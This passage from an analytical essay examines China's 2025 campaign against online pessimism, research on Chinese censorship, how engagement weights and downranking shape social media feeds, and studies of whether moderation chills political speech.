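The authorities didn't explain the penalties for Hu, Zhang and Lan, so any match between their posts and the campaign's four targets is a guess. Hu's ban may not have been part of the campaign, because Wang dates it to the campaign's first day but cites a news report from two days earlier.

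Less famous users got into trouble for posts closer to public policy. Kuo reports that officials in Zhengzhou investigated two account owners for portraying the city unfavourably, and that the regulator in Xi'an punished five for "false information" about house prices and property rules. Weibo, a microblogging platform, suspended more than 1,200 accounts for rumours about the economy and welfare programmes. Some of the rumours may have been false, but only the authorities and the platform have published a judgment.

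### When the offence is a mood

The CAC ordered platforms to remove posts that use isolated events to point to wider social problems, a practice it calls "malicious misinterpretation". But much political criticism starts with a single event, as when parents hear about spoiled food at one school and ask what inspectors are doing at the others.

A post could be true and never mention the government, yet still resemble the content the campaign targets. Suppose a graduate writes that she has sent off 300 job applications without getting an interview. She is only describing her own experience, but if she adds that her degree was a waste of money, she comes close to saying that education is useless. If she says her classmates are no better off, a moderator could accuse her of exaggerating isolated cases. If thousands of people share her post, it looks like the amplification of despair.

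She would also find it hard to defend herself. Someone accused of spreading a rumour can try to prove it true, and the German Constitutional Court's test requires judges to consider whether a remark has a harmless meaning, but no evidence could show that a post is not excessively gloomy. Politeness would not help her either, because a rule against pessimism applies to polite complaints as well as angry ones. A toxicity classifier, by contrast, would probably give the graduate a low score because she insults nobody.

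In practice, "negative" seems to include ways of life that the government doesn't want people to copy. CCTV's commentary counted the comment "stay single and childless for peace of mind", posted under a story about a domestic conflict, as inciting extreme antagonism between groups. One of the banned "lying flat" bloggers, who slept in internet cafes and hostels and lived on one cheap takeaway a day, often looked cheerful, according to Global Voices. Since his mood can't have been the problem, the censors presumably disliked the example he set by being content without a career, a family or much spending.

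China has signed but never ratified the UN treaty that protects criticism of officials, and many of these people had not even criticised one.

### What censors used to leave alone

The best-known research on Chinese censorship found that people could complain quite freely. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after they appeared, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13%.

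The researchers identified 87 bursts of discussion, traced each to an event, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the usual share for that topic. Deletions rose sharply when the event involved protests or might lead to them, and censors also deleted posts that took the government's side. Deletions also rose for pornography and criticism of the censors, but not for arguments about government policy, even vicious ones. One heavily censored burst came in 2011, when people in Zhejiang were panic-buying salt because of a false rumour that it protected against radiation from Fukushima. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had brought crowds to the shops.

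That study missed posts that filters had stopped before publication, so for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment in which they opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted about 1,200 posts. Some posts supported the government and others opposed it, and they covered events with and without the potential for collective action. Posts about events that had this potential were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored. Criticising the government made no clear difference to the likelihood of censorship.

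Later researchers qualified this. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky reanalysed the 2013 data in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) and argued that much of the tolerated criticism concerned policies on which the government had invited comments, and that unsolicited criticism was more likely to be censored. In *Who Not What* (2021), Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller studied which users a social media company reported to the authorities. They found that who users were mattered more than what they wrote, and that influential users attracted the most attention. On that account, the 2025 campaign continued an existing practice when it made examples of famous influencers.

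The 2025 campaign suggests that officials now object to complaints long before there is any crowd. Under the pattern King, Pan and Roberts described, the graduate's post would probably have stayed up unless unemployed graduates were already protesting. But the motive may be much the same. If leaders believe that shared despair can turn into protest, suppressing it is an early way to prevent collective action.

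The evidence for a change is also much weaker than the evidence for the old pattern. The old pattern is supported by millions of posts and an experiment, and the change only by an official notice, a few totals and some well-known accounts. Nobody has shown that censors delete a larger share of ordinary complaints than they did in 2011. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with gloomy and cheerful versions of the same post about looking for work.

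### People, keywords and models

The CAC mostly leaves companies to find the offending posts. A company risks a penalty if it deletes too little, whereas deleting too much annoys some of its users. Earlier that September, the regulator had disciplined Weibo and two other large platforms, partly for letting trivial celebrity news trend. Wang writes that platforms responded to the vague criteria by indiscriminately restricting the reach of posts or deleting them. China Media Project likewise argues that campaigns of this kind work through fear, because a platform that doesn't know exactly what is prohibited will delete more to be safe. Their reasoning is convincing, but neither counts the posts that were wrongly deleted.

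Better evidence about the tools comes from outside this campaign. For a 2014 study, King, Pan and Roberts set up their own Chinese social media site, bought the moderation software that such sites use and asked the supplier's support staff how to run it. The software could hold back posts containing chosen keywords until a person had read them. About two thirds of the 100 sites in the study's experiment held back at least some posts. The keywords worked badly and often held back posts by the government's supporters, who used the same words as its critics.

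The state news agency Xinhua (2026) described newer methods in a report on a campaign against the misuse of AI. Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known content, and the AI company Zhipu had built a moderation model that handles several types of media. Officials in Guangdong combined automated patrols with human checks. Chinese companies therefore have keyword filters, classifiers and human reviewers, but it isn't publicly known which of these found the gloomy posts in 2025.

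Platforms probably automated some of the moderation. After the actor Yu Menglong fell to his death on 11 September, Weibo deleted more than 100,000 posts in 13 days for spreading unproven rumours about how he died. That is about 7,700 a day, which a team of people could delete by hand, but they would need software to find them among Weibo's other posts. Pessimism is harder to search for because the slang changes. A filter can block "lying flat", but Liu reports that young people had already begun to call themselves "rat people". A language model would be better suited to enforcing a rule against pessimism, but no published evidence shows that platforms used one for this. The bans on famous influencers across several platforms look more like the result of human instructions.

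### What followed in 2026

The two-month campaign ended in November 2025, but the approach continued. On 28 November President Xi Jinping told the party's leadership that the party could not govern for long unless it met the challenge of the internet. China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* (2026) reports that the speech caused a stir when a party journal published it a year later. Xi wanted platforms and independent creators to spread "positive energy", and the authorities to use technology more effectively to stop inflammatory behaviour from spreading offline. Most of the online comments that China Digital Times collected predicted more crackdowns, but the outlet documents censorship, so its selection may not be typical.

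Meanwhile, the CAC had turned parts of the campaign into permanent rules. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) describes regulations for content creators and their agencies that took effect on 1 September 2026. They prohibit fabrication and "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information", which need not be false. They also forbid agencies and their creators to assist in online abuse, which could cover doxxing tutorials and insults for hire, according to experts cited by TMTPost. Zheng also reports that police punished two people for mocking a village official over her "gold" earrings.

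A separate campaign in 2026 applied similar ideas to criticism of companies. Xinhua reports that by September, regulators and platforms had removed more than 1.56 million items and acted against 26,000 accounts. Some of the accounts had published falsehoods for money. Others had compiled negative information about companies or revived old stories, as consumers also do when they warn others about a firm's record.

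In December 2026, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, wrote in a party journal that all Qinglang campaigns from 2021 to 2025 had together removed 828 million items and penalised 170 million accounts. That is about 450,000 items a day, but the total includes all kinds of illegal and "undesirable" content, and Zhuang did not say how much of it was pessimistic. He listed the incitement of emotional antagonism among the problems the CAC had kept working on, and called for better automated recognition to control "inflammatory" behaviour online.

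## Ranking hostile posts lower instead of removing them

Chinese platforms responded to the campaign against pessimism partly by limiting how far posts could spread. Platforms elsewhere do the same with posts that are hostile but break no rule. Downranking leaves a post online, but a post that drops far enough has hardly any readers, so the effect can be close to that of deletion.

### How a feed puts posts in order

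For each user, the feed software gathers posts that it could show, predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of one reaction, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Posts with the highest scores go to the top. The documentation X publishes with its code describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions.

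A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Suppose a user's neighbour has posted a picture of a puppy, and a colleague has complained that the government is closing the local clinic. The model estimates a 10% chance that the user will like the puppy picture and no chance of an "angry" reaction. For the complaint, it estimates a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an "angry" reaction. A like has a weight of 1.

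| Weight of "angry" | Score of the complaint | Score of the puppy | On top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | 0.10 | Complaint |
| 4 | 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 | 0.10 | Complaint |
| 1.5 | 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085 | 0.10 | Puppy |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Puppy |

The order flips at a weight of 2, although the posts and the user are the same. The four weights in the table are the ones Facebook used between 2017 and 2020.

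Weights can also be negative. Social Media Today lists the penalties X applied in 2026 when it expected a hostile response: −234 for a report, −59 for muting the author, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. If a government's supporters tend to report posts that attack it, these weights will push such posts down in those supporters' feeds, even though no classifier has judged the posts' tone.

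### Facebook's "angry" reaction

In 2016 Facebook added the reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to reconstruct how the company weighted them.

In 2017 Facebook counted each of the five emoji reactions as much as five likes. People were posting and talking to each other less, and Facebook reasoned that picking an emoji took more effort than tapping "like", so the post had probably affected the person more. In 2018 it lowered the weight of every reaction to four likes. By 2019 its data scientists had found that "angry" reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality political news, and its researchers described politicians as exploiting the reaction. Staff proposed a lower weight for "angry" that year, but the company decided against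 treating emotions differently. In 2020, after further research showed that people disliked getting "angry" reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut all the reactions to one and a half likes. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals around the same time, for instance by no longer counting one-character comments, so the change to the anger signal may not explain all of the improvement.

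Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline singles out anger when all five reactions had the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The documents support this, showing that in a typical week people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five likes each, the angry clicks would have been worth about 2.1 billion likes, or 3% of the actual likes. Angry clicks therefore had little influence on the feed as a whole, but they could still decide the position of a post that mostly made people angry, as political posts often do.

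An "angry" reaction also doesn't show what the reader is angry about. Someone who clicks "angry" under a report about a bribed minister is probably angry with the minister and glad to have seen the report. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged people to use the reaction for things they disliked, although the algorithm would then show them more of those things. One employee pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

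If "angry" reactions have a weight of zero, they no longer raise the report about the minister, but likes and comments still can. Facebook had gone further in April 2019, when it introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of "angry" reactions. It is unclear from the documents where Facebook used this, but in 2021 a spokesperson still gave such posts as an example of content the company wanted to distribute less. Such a demotion would lower the report's ranking because its readers reacted angrily to bribery.

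Demotion was also least effective against the most successful posts. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a handful scored as much as a billion, so they stayed on top even after Facebook halved their scores. An ordinary person's complaint about a clinic would have lost readers, while a viral post that Facebook considered harmful might not have.

### Meta's limits on political content

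Social Media Today reports that Facebook's parent company, Meta, also steadily reduced all kinds of political content in feeds for four years before reversing course in January 2025. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram and Threads, had long argued that it was not the company's place to show people political posts from accounts they didn't follow. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he said the company was recommending such posts again because many users had asked for them and because it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around political content.

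A limit on all political content ignores tone, so angry critics lose no more reach than calm ones. It also treats posts for and against the government alike, but a minister can still reach people through television and press conferences, while someone with 200 followers needs recommendations to reach strangers. The limit also requires a line between political and other posts, which Mosseri found difficult to draw. A complaint about a closed clinic is about both politics and the author's life, and the author may not think of it as political.

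### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured how Twitter's algorithm treated political posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, later published in *PNAS Nexus*). In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

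The political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. They also made readers angrier, by 0.37 standard deviations, and were more hostile to the other political side. Users liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, although Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

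Engagement ranking therefore gives angry posts some extra reach, whether they criticize the government or support it. For angry critics, this may offset part of the reach they lose to a toxicity filter. People who calmly explain what is wrong with a policy lose out.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained. In a feed like that, a government's supporters would see fewer harsh criticisms of it, while its opponents would still see plenty. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. With more to choose from, a real platform might find civil criticism that both sides were willing to read.

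The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. X has since replaced the algorithm, but the problem seems to persist. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a newer study found X's feed prioritized engagement above everything else and showed more "ragebait" to Democrats than to others, for unclear reasons.

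### Reranking people's feeds before an election

Outside researchers normally need a platform's cooperation to test a different ranking, but Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that such researchers rarely get it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a browser extension that reordered X's feed before the user saw it. Their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* on 27 November 2025.

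The researchers recruited American X users in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. All had agreed to take part and identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days.

A small model picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now very old, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one:

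| Category | What the model looked for |
| --- | --- |
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters |
| Undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for the party's benefit |
| Partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side |
| Undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore democratic practices to elect one's own candidates |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party |
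| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side |
| Biased evaluation of facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other side's worldview |

The system flagged a post if at least four answers were yes. Before the intervention, about a third of the political posts that participants saw met this threshold. These posts made up 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

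There were two parallel experiments, each with a control group whose feeds stayed the same. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts down. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted additional flagged posts near the top. Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100, both in short surveys inside the feed and the day after the experiment. These are the differences from the control groups:

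| Rating | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes measured the day after with about three years of change in Americans' hostility toward the opposing party. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the increase in warmth. The effects on anger and sadness were probably brief, since they did not appear in the final survey. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly, which suggests that a platform could rank this way without losing much business. The results come from committed partisans using X on a computer, and nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond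 a day.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants over six months. One ranking raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and lowered those with insults, identity attacks or moral outrage. This ranking reduced hostility between parties by 0.042 standard deviations, a very small amount. Another, which only raised the constructive posts, had no significant effect, but the difference between the two rankings was not significant either.

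This ranking penalises moral outrage alongside insults, although Srinivasan defends such outrage as apt when the wrong is real. A third ranking, which added news from reliable sources with varied politics and lowered no posts for their tone, reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility without ranking angry posts lower. However, people who received the added news reported worse experiences on the platforms.

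Downranking might also bring back people whom hostility has driven away. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, looked for this effect on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. Their trial hid posts that Perspective had scored at 0.70 or more from the feeds of half of its 100,000 users. Those users' views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but over 60 days they did not visit, read or post significantly more than the other half. Nextdoor users sign up with their real names and addresses, and most are not politicians receiving threats, so the result may not apply to people who face sustained abuse.

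### When harsh criticism fits the categories

The eight categories were meant to identify threats to democracy, but the rule flags any post that fits at least four of them, regardless of how serious they are. In participants' feeds, animosity, distrust, distance and biased evaluation tended to occur together, and a post that fits those four is flagged even if it contains nothing violent or undemocratic. Undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates also tended to occur together, but a post that fits only those three categories is not flagged.

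The instructions to the model were also broader than the category names suggest. Biased evaluation could include discussing a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which nearly all political criticism does. Social distance could include terms that increase distrust. Someone might write, "The governing party lied to us about the clinic closures. Don't believe a word they say, and don't let our side make another deal with them." This post accuses a party of lying about a policy and contains no threat, but a model could still classify it as showing animosity, social distance, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation, and the post would then rank lower.

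A good model would distinguish dislike of a party's conduct in office from dislike of the people who vote for it. In earlier tests the classifier agreed with trained annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but the definition they were all applying was still broad. Some definitions would also work badly in other countries. The researchers include challenging the legitimacy of election results among their examples of undemocratic practices, but critics of a government that has rigged a vote have to challenge the result.

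Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". But for most readers, ranking the posts lower was close to deleting them. Each flagged post dropped by its position multiplied by the number of categories it met and by ten, so a post in third place that met four categories dropped 120 places. Half of the participants viewed no more than 94 posts a day, and participants' exposure to flagged posts fell by 91%.

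Authors also have little chance to appeal, because platforms typically don't tell them that their posts have been demoted, as Grüning and Katsaros note, although EU law requires platforms to disclose some demotions. X made its ranking and filtering code public in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), but authors who know that a report subtracts 234 points still don't know how many reports X predicted for their posts. Published weights also go out of date quickly, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out about an earlier release.

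Defenders of downranking can reply that every way of ordering a feed favours some people. A chronological feed favours those who post constantly, and an engagement ranking favours those who provoke a reaction. No author has a right to the top of someone else's feed, and an angry post may have got there only because the platform rewards anger. Milli and colleagues' finding on anger supports this reply. Piccardi and colleagues' data complicate it, since flagged posts were liked slightly less often than other political posts (4.6% of views against 5.2%), so readers don't reward every kind of hostility.

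The reply is a good argument for removing a bonus, as Facebook did when it cut the weight of "angry" to zero, but a weaker one for penalizing a post for what it says. Without the bonus, the complaint about the clinic competes with the post about the puppy on the same terms. Under the eight-category rule, the complaint would rank lower even if most readers wanted to see it, because a model had flagged its content. Language models, which Meta already uses to enforce its rules, make it easy to apply such penalties to every political post.

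### Whether critics of the government lose more readers

None of these experiments measured how much reach criticism of a government loses when a platform downranks hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Before the intervention, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds met the threshold, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. A Democrat was president, so the rule would have downranked a larger share of the political posts in opposition voters' feeds. But the study did not record whom the posts attacked, and some of the flagged posts in Republicans' feeds may have been about protesters, journalists or other Republicans.

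Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, came closer by comparing accounts for and against President Trump while he was in office. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts that took sides on Trump, immigration enforcement or Israel and Palestine. Their pooled analysis of the hourly figures overstated the evidence that the two sides' reach differed. It practically ruled out chance, but it counted dozens of readings of the same video as separate evidence, even though consecutive readings are almost identical.

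The difference disappeared in a comparison of whole accounts. Pro-Trump accounts had greater reach relative to their followers in about 54% of pairings with anti-Trump accounts, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Anti-Trump videos received more reactions per view. The study therefore found no sign that TikTok was strongly suppressing the president's critics. However, the comparison included only 31 accounts, and the confidence interval for the share of pairings in which pro-Trump accounts had greater reach extends to almost 75%.

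The comparison was also between sides rather than between angry and calm posts, so it could have missed a penalty applied only to angry critics. Views depend on both what TikTok shows people and what they choose to watch, and only the company's own records could separate the two effects.

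## Do moderated users stop speaking about politics?

Nobody can count the posts that people decide not to write, although a platform can count the posts it deletes or downranks. A woman whose complaint about a clinic disappears may word the next one more carefully, or she may give up on politics and post about other subjects. Moderation has a chilling effect if she withholds lawful criticism because she fears another penalty.

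### Three responses that look alike

Suppose a man writes ten posts a month. Six are about football, three criticise a minister, and one threatens him. The platform deletes the threat. He may then stop making threats, express the same grievance lawfully, or stop writing about the minister.

| Month | Football | Criticism | Threats | All posts | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the deletion | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
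| After, if he drops the threats | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| After, if he rephrases | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After, if he withdraws | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Only the last row shows a chilling effect. Most studies of moderation record only the last two columns, which are the same whether people withdraw or rephrase. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check what people wrote about. Habibi and colleagues did look at topics, but they measured only what a filter deletes and did not measure what people avoid afterwards.

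Some silent people don't appear in the data. A user who keeps quiet because a friend lost an account has no moderation record, and someone who quits drops out of any study of those who stay. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Moderators there removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, often hours after they appeared. The researchers used this delay to separate the effect of a removal from the effect of having been in a heated argument. They found that a removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, and found no evidence that it changed how much people took part. But they studied only people who kept using the forum, so they missed anyone a removal had silenced completely.

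### After a deletion

The best evidence on automated deletion comes from Facebook in the summer of 2022, well before Meta's switch to language models. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million public comments by American adults. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement, the category under which Meta deleted "death to Khamenei". Facebook hid a comment without telling the commenter if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and sent a warning if the score passed a higher one.

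Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are very similar, so if their authors behave differently afterwards, the deletion is probably the reason. There were exceptions on both sides, since Facebook left up some comments above the threshold and deleted some below it, for instance after a user's report. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion:

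effect of a deletion = (later comments, just above − later comments, just below) / (share deleted, just above − share deleted, just below)

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later commenting by two comments on average, the effect of a deletion would be a loss of four comments. These are the actual estimates for people with no recent violations, with 95% confidence intervals:

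| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts written | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to +1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Users just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, so a deletion cut commenting by roughly a third. It also cut violations by about half. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that the drop in commenting faded while the drop in violations lasted, and they conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. That is plausible, but the four-week estimate is too imprecise to confirm that commenting fully recovered, since it is also compatible with a loss of ten comments.

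The first week looks worse than their conclusion suggests. After a deletion, people wrote 4.6 fewer comments, of which Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about 0.12. So for every violation prevented, about 38 permitted comments went unwritten. Some of these would presumably have continued the same quarrel, since a deletion in a short thread also led other people to write about seven fewer comments there. Still, losing a third of a week's comments matters in the last week before an election. The researchers did not record whether the comments were about politics or whether Facebook had been right to delete them.

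Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what its author did next, probably because people can't react to a penalty they haven't noticed. Many Reddit users don't notice removals either. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 users, who responded a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Of these respondents, 42% had not known about the removal until the researchers wrote to them. When asked about posting in the same community again, 43% of respondents thought they were likely to do so and 34% thought it unlikely.

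People who had spent longer on a post were less inclined to come back after it was removed. The link was weak, but it suggests that removals may discourage careful writers more than people who dash off an insult. More than a third of the participants did not understand why their post had been removed. Someone who doesn't know which part of a post broke the rules can't correct just that part, and may decide to avoid the whole subject. However, the answers about coming back are only stated intentions, and the participants were the 8% of invited users who replied, most of them young men.

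Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, looked at behaviour instead. They collected 11.8 million removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and gave each affected user a score for "self-censorship", based on how much the user posted before and after:

x = ln [posts after / (posts before + 1)]

score = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443 × (x + 1.846)))

The extra 1 stands for the removed post. The score reaches 0.5 when posting falls by about 84%, a drop that only one in twenty Reddit users shows from one month to the next. The average score was 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for formatting errors. These scores are useful for comparing groups, but they don't show how many people a removal silenced, because the formula gives 0.065 to someone whose posting doesn't change, and ordinary ups and downs in posting push the average higher.

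Scores were lowest after removals by bots. They were 0.072 higher after removals by individual moderators and 0.085 higher after removals in the name of a whole moderation team. Zhou and colleagues think people take a bot's decision less personally, while an anonymous team seems impossible to appeal to. If they are right, each automated removal drives away fewer people than a human one, though a platform that automates may remove many more posts.

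But the bots often removed posts for different reasons than individual moderators did. More than half of the bots' removals concerned matters such as new or unverified accounts, and only 0.5% concerned harmful content, compared with almost 4% for individual moderators. The gap persisted within each type of violation and was widest for harmful content, but human moderators may still have handled the more contentious posts. The score also counts everyone who stops posting in the same way, including people who only wanted an answer to one question.

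Other research on Reddit suggests that users learn from having posts removed. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study of about 10,000 users by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, especially if moderators had explained the decision. Shan and Qiu treat upvotes as a sign of quality. But readers in political communities also upvote opinions they share, so a critic who learned to withhold an unpopular view would be counted as writing better posts.

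### A warning before posting

When a platform warns people before they post, it has both the draft and the final version, so researchers can see who drops a remark and who rephrases it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) report in *Reconsidering Tweets* on a six-week experiment that Twitter, their employer at the time, ran in early 2021. It involved 219,052 users who were about to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. Twitter showed a random half of them their reply again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send, edit or delete it.

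They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become milder and three had become more offensive. The other 60 were as offensive as before, often because the user had changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks in a swear word. Overall, about 8% of the replies became milder.

People who received the warnings sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. Their total number of replies did not change significantly, and any fall was probably no more than about 1%. They also received slightly fewer offensive replies from others. This is the best evidence that a platform can reduce hostility without reducing participation.

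Katsaros and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about fear, because the warning threatened no penalty. People could still press "Tweet", and they did so more often the more they saw the message. The study also examined only the edited replies, not the roughly 19,000 that people cancelled. Many of the cancelled replies were probably just abuse. Others may have been rude but lawful complaints to a politician, and the people who wrote them may not have tried again in politer words.

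### Fear of being watched or disliked

The best-known attempt to detect a chilling effect in behaviour looked at what people read rather than what they wrote. Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to Wikipedia articles about terrorism before and after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. The comparison covered 48 articles, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that people in a survey considered especially private. If fear caused the fall, it kept people from reading articles they had a legal right to read.

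Interest in terrorism, however, rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised traffic shortly before the disclosures, in which case some decline would have followed anyway. The larger fall for private topics is harder to explain that way. Page views also can't show who stopped reading or why.

Even if fear of surveillance explains the whole decline, moderation may not have the same effect. The readers Penney studied had reason to fear a state that could arrest and imprison them, whereas most moderated users risk losing a post or an account. People who might be prosecuted in Germany for insulting a politician face a risk more like the one those readers feared.

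Many people worry more about other users than about the platform or the state. X used to let everyone see who had liked a post, then limited this to the post's author and the person who liked it. The change did not lead people to like more posts that might damage their reputation, according to *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026), although it should have if embarrassment had been holding them back. Perhaps few people had been holding back, or perhaps they didn't trust the new setting. Liking a post is also a much smaller commitment than writing one.

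*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to explain how moderation could silence people who have never broken a rule. When a platform removes toxic posts, the remaining posts reach more readers. Most of those extra readers are on the majority side, so they tend to be friendly to majority authors and hostile to minority ones.

A simplified example shows the mechanism. Suppose 60% of users support the government and 40% oppose it. A civil post reaches 100 people before moderation and 120 after. Its author gains 1 point for each reader on the same side, loses 1 for each reader on the other side, and gains 22 from the satisfaction of speaking out.

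| Author | Before moderation | After moderation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter | 60 − 40 + 22 = 42 | 72 − 48 + 22 = 46 |
| Opponent | 40 − 60 + 22 = 2 | 48 − 72 + 22 = −2 |

The opponent now has more to lose than to gain from posting, so she stops, even though the platform removed nothing she wrote. This isn't strictly a chilling effect, because she fears readers' reactions rather than a penalty, but the debate still loses her criticism.

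The effect depends on an audience that mostly favors one side and on strong dislike between the sides. On a platform where most users oppose the government, its supporters would fall silent instead. Bao and Liu also assume that toxic users can't learn to write civilly, although some of the Twitter users did.

They have no data of their own, but they cite research on Reddit's 2020 ban of several toxic communities. Some toxic users became more active elsewhere, but most former members, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped. A critic of moderation would expect this pattern, though it may also have arisen simply because the ban closed the places where these people used to talk.

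### Whether hiding abuse brings people back

Abuse silences people too, according to the surveys of members of parliament and of politically active Germans. Pradel and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which roughly four in ten Americans had experienced online harassment and vulnerable people suffered a disproportionate share of the harm. They also review studies that link toxic speech to fear among minorities, though in some other studies incivility made people more interested in politics.

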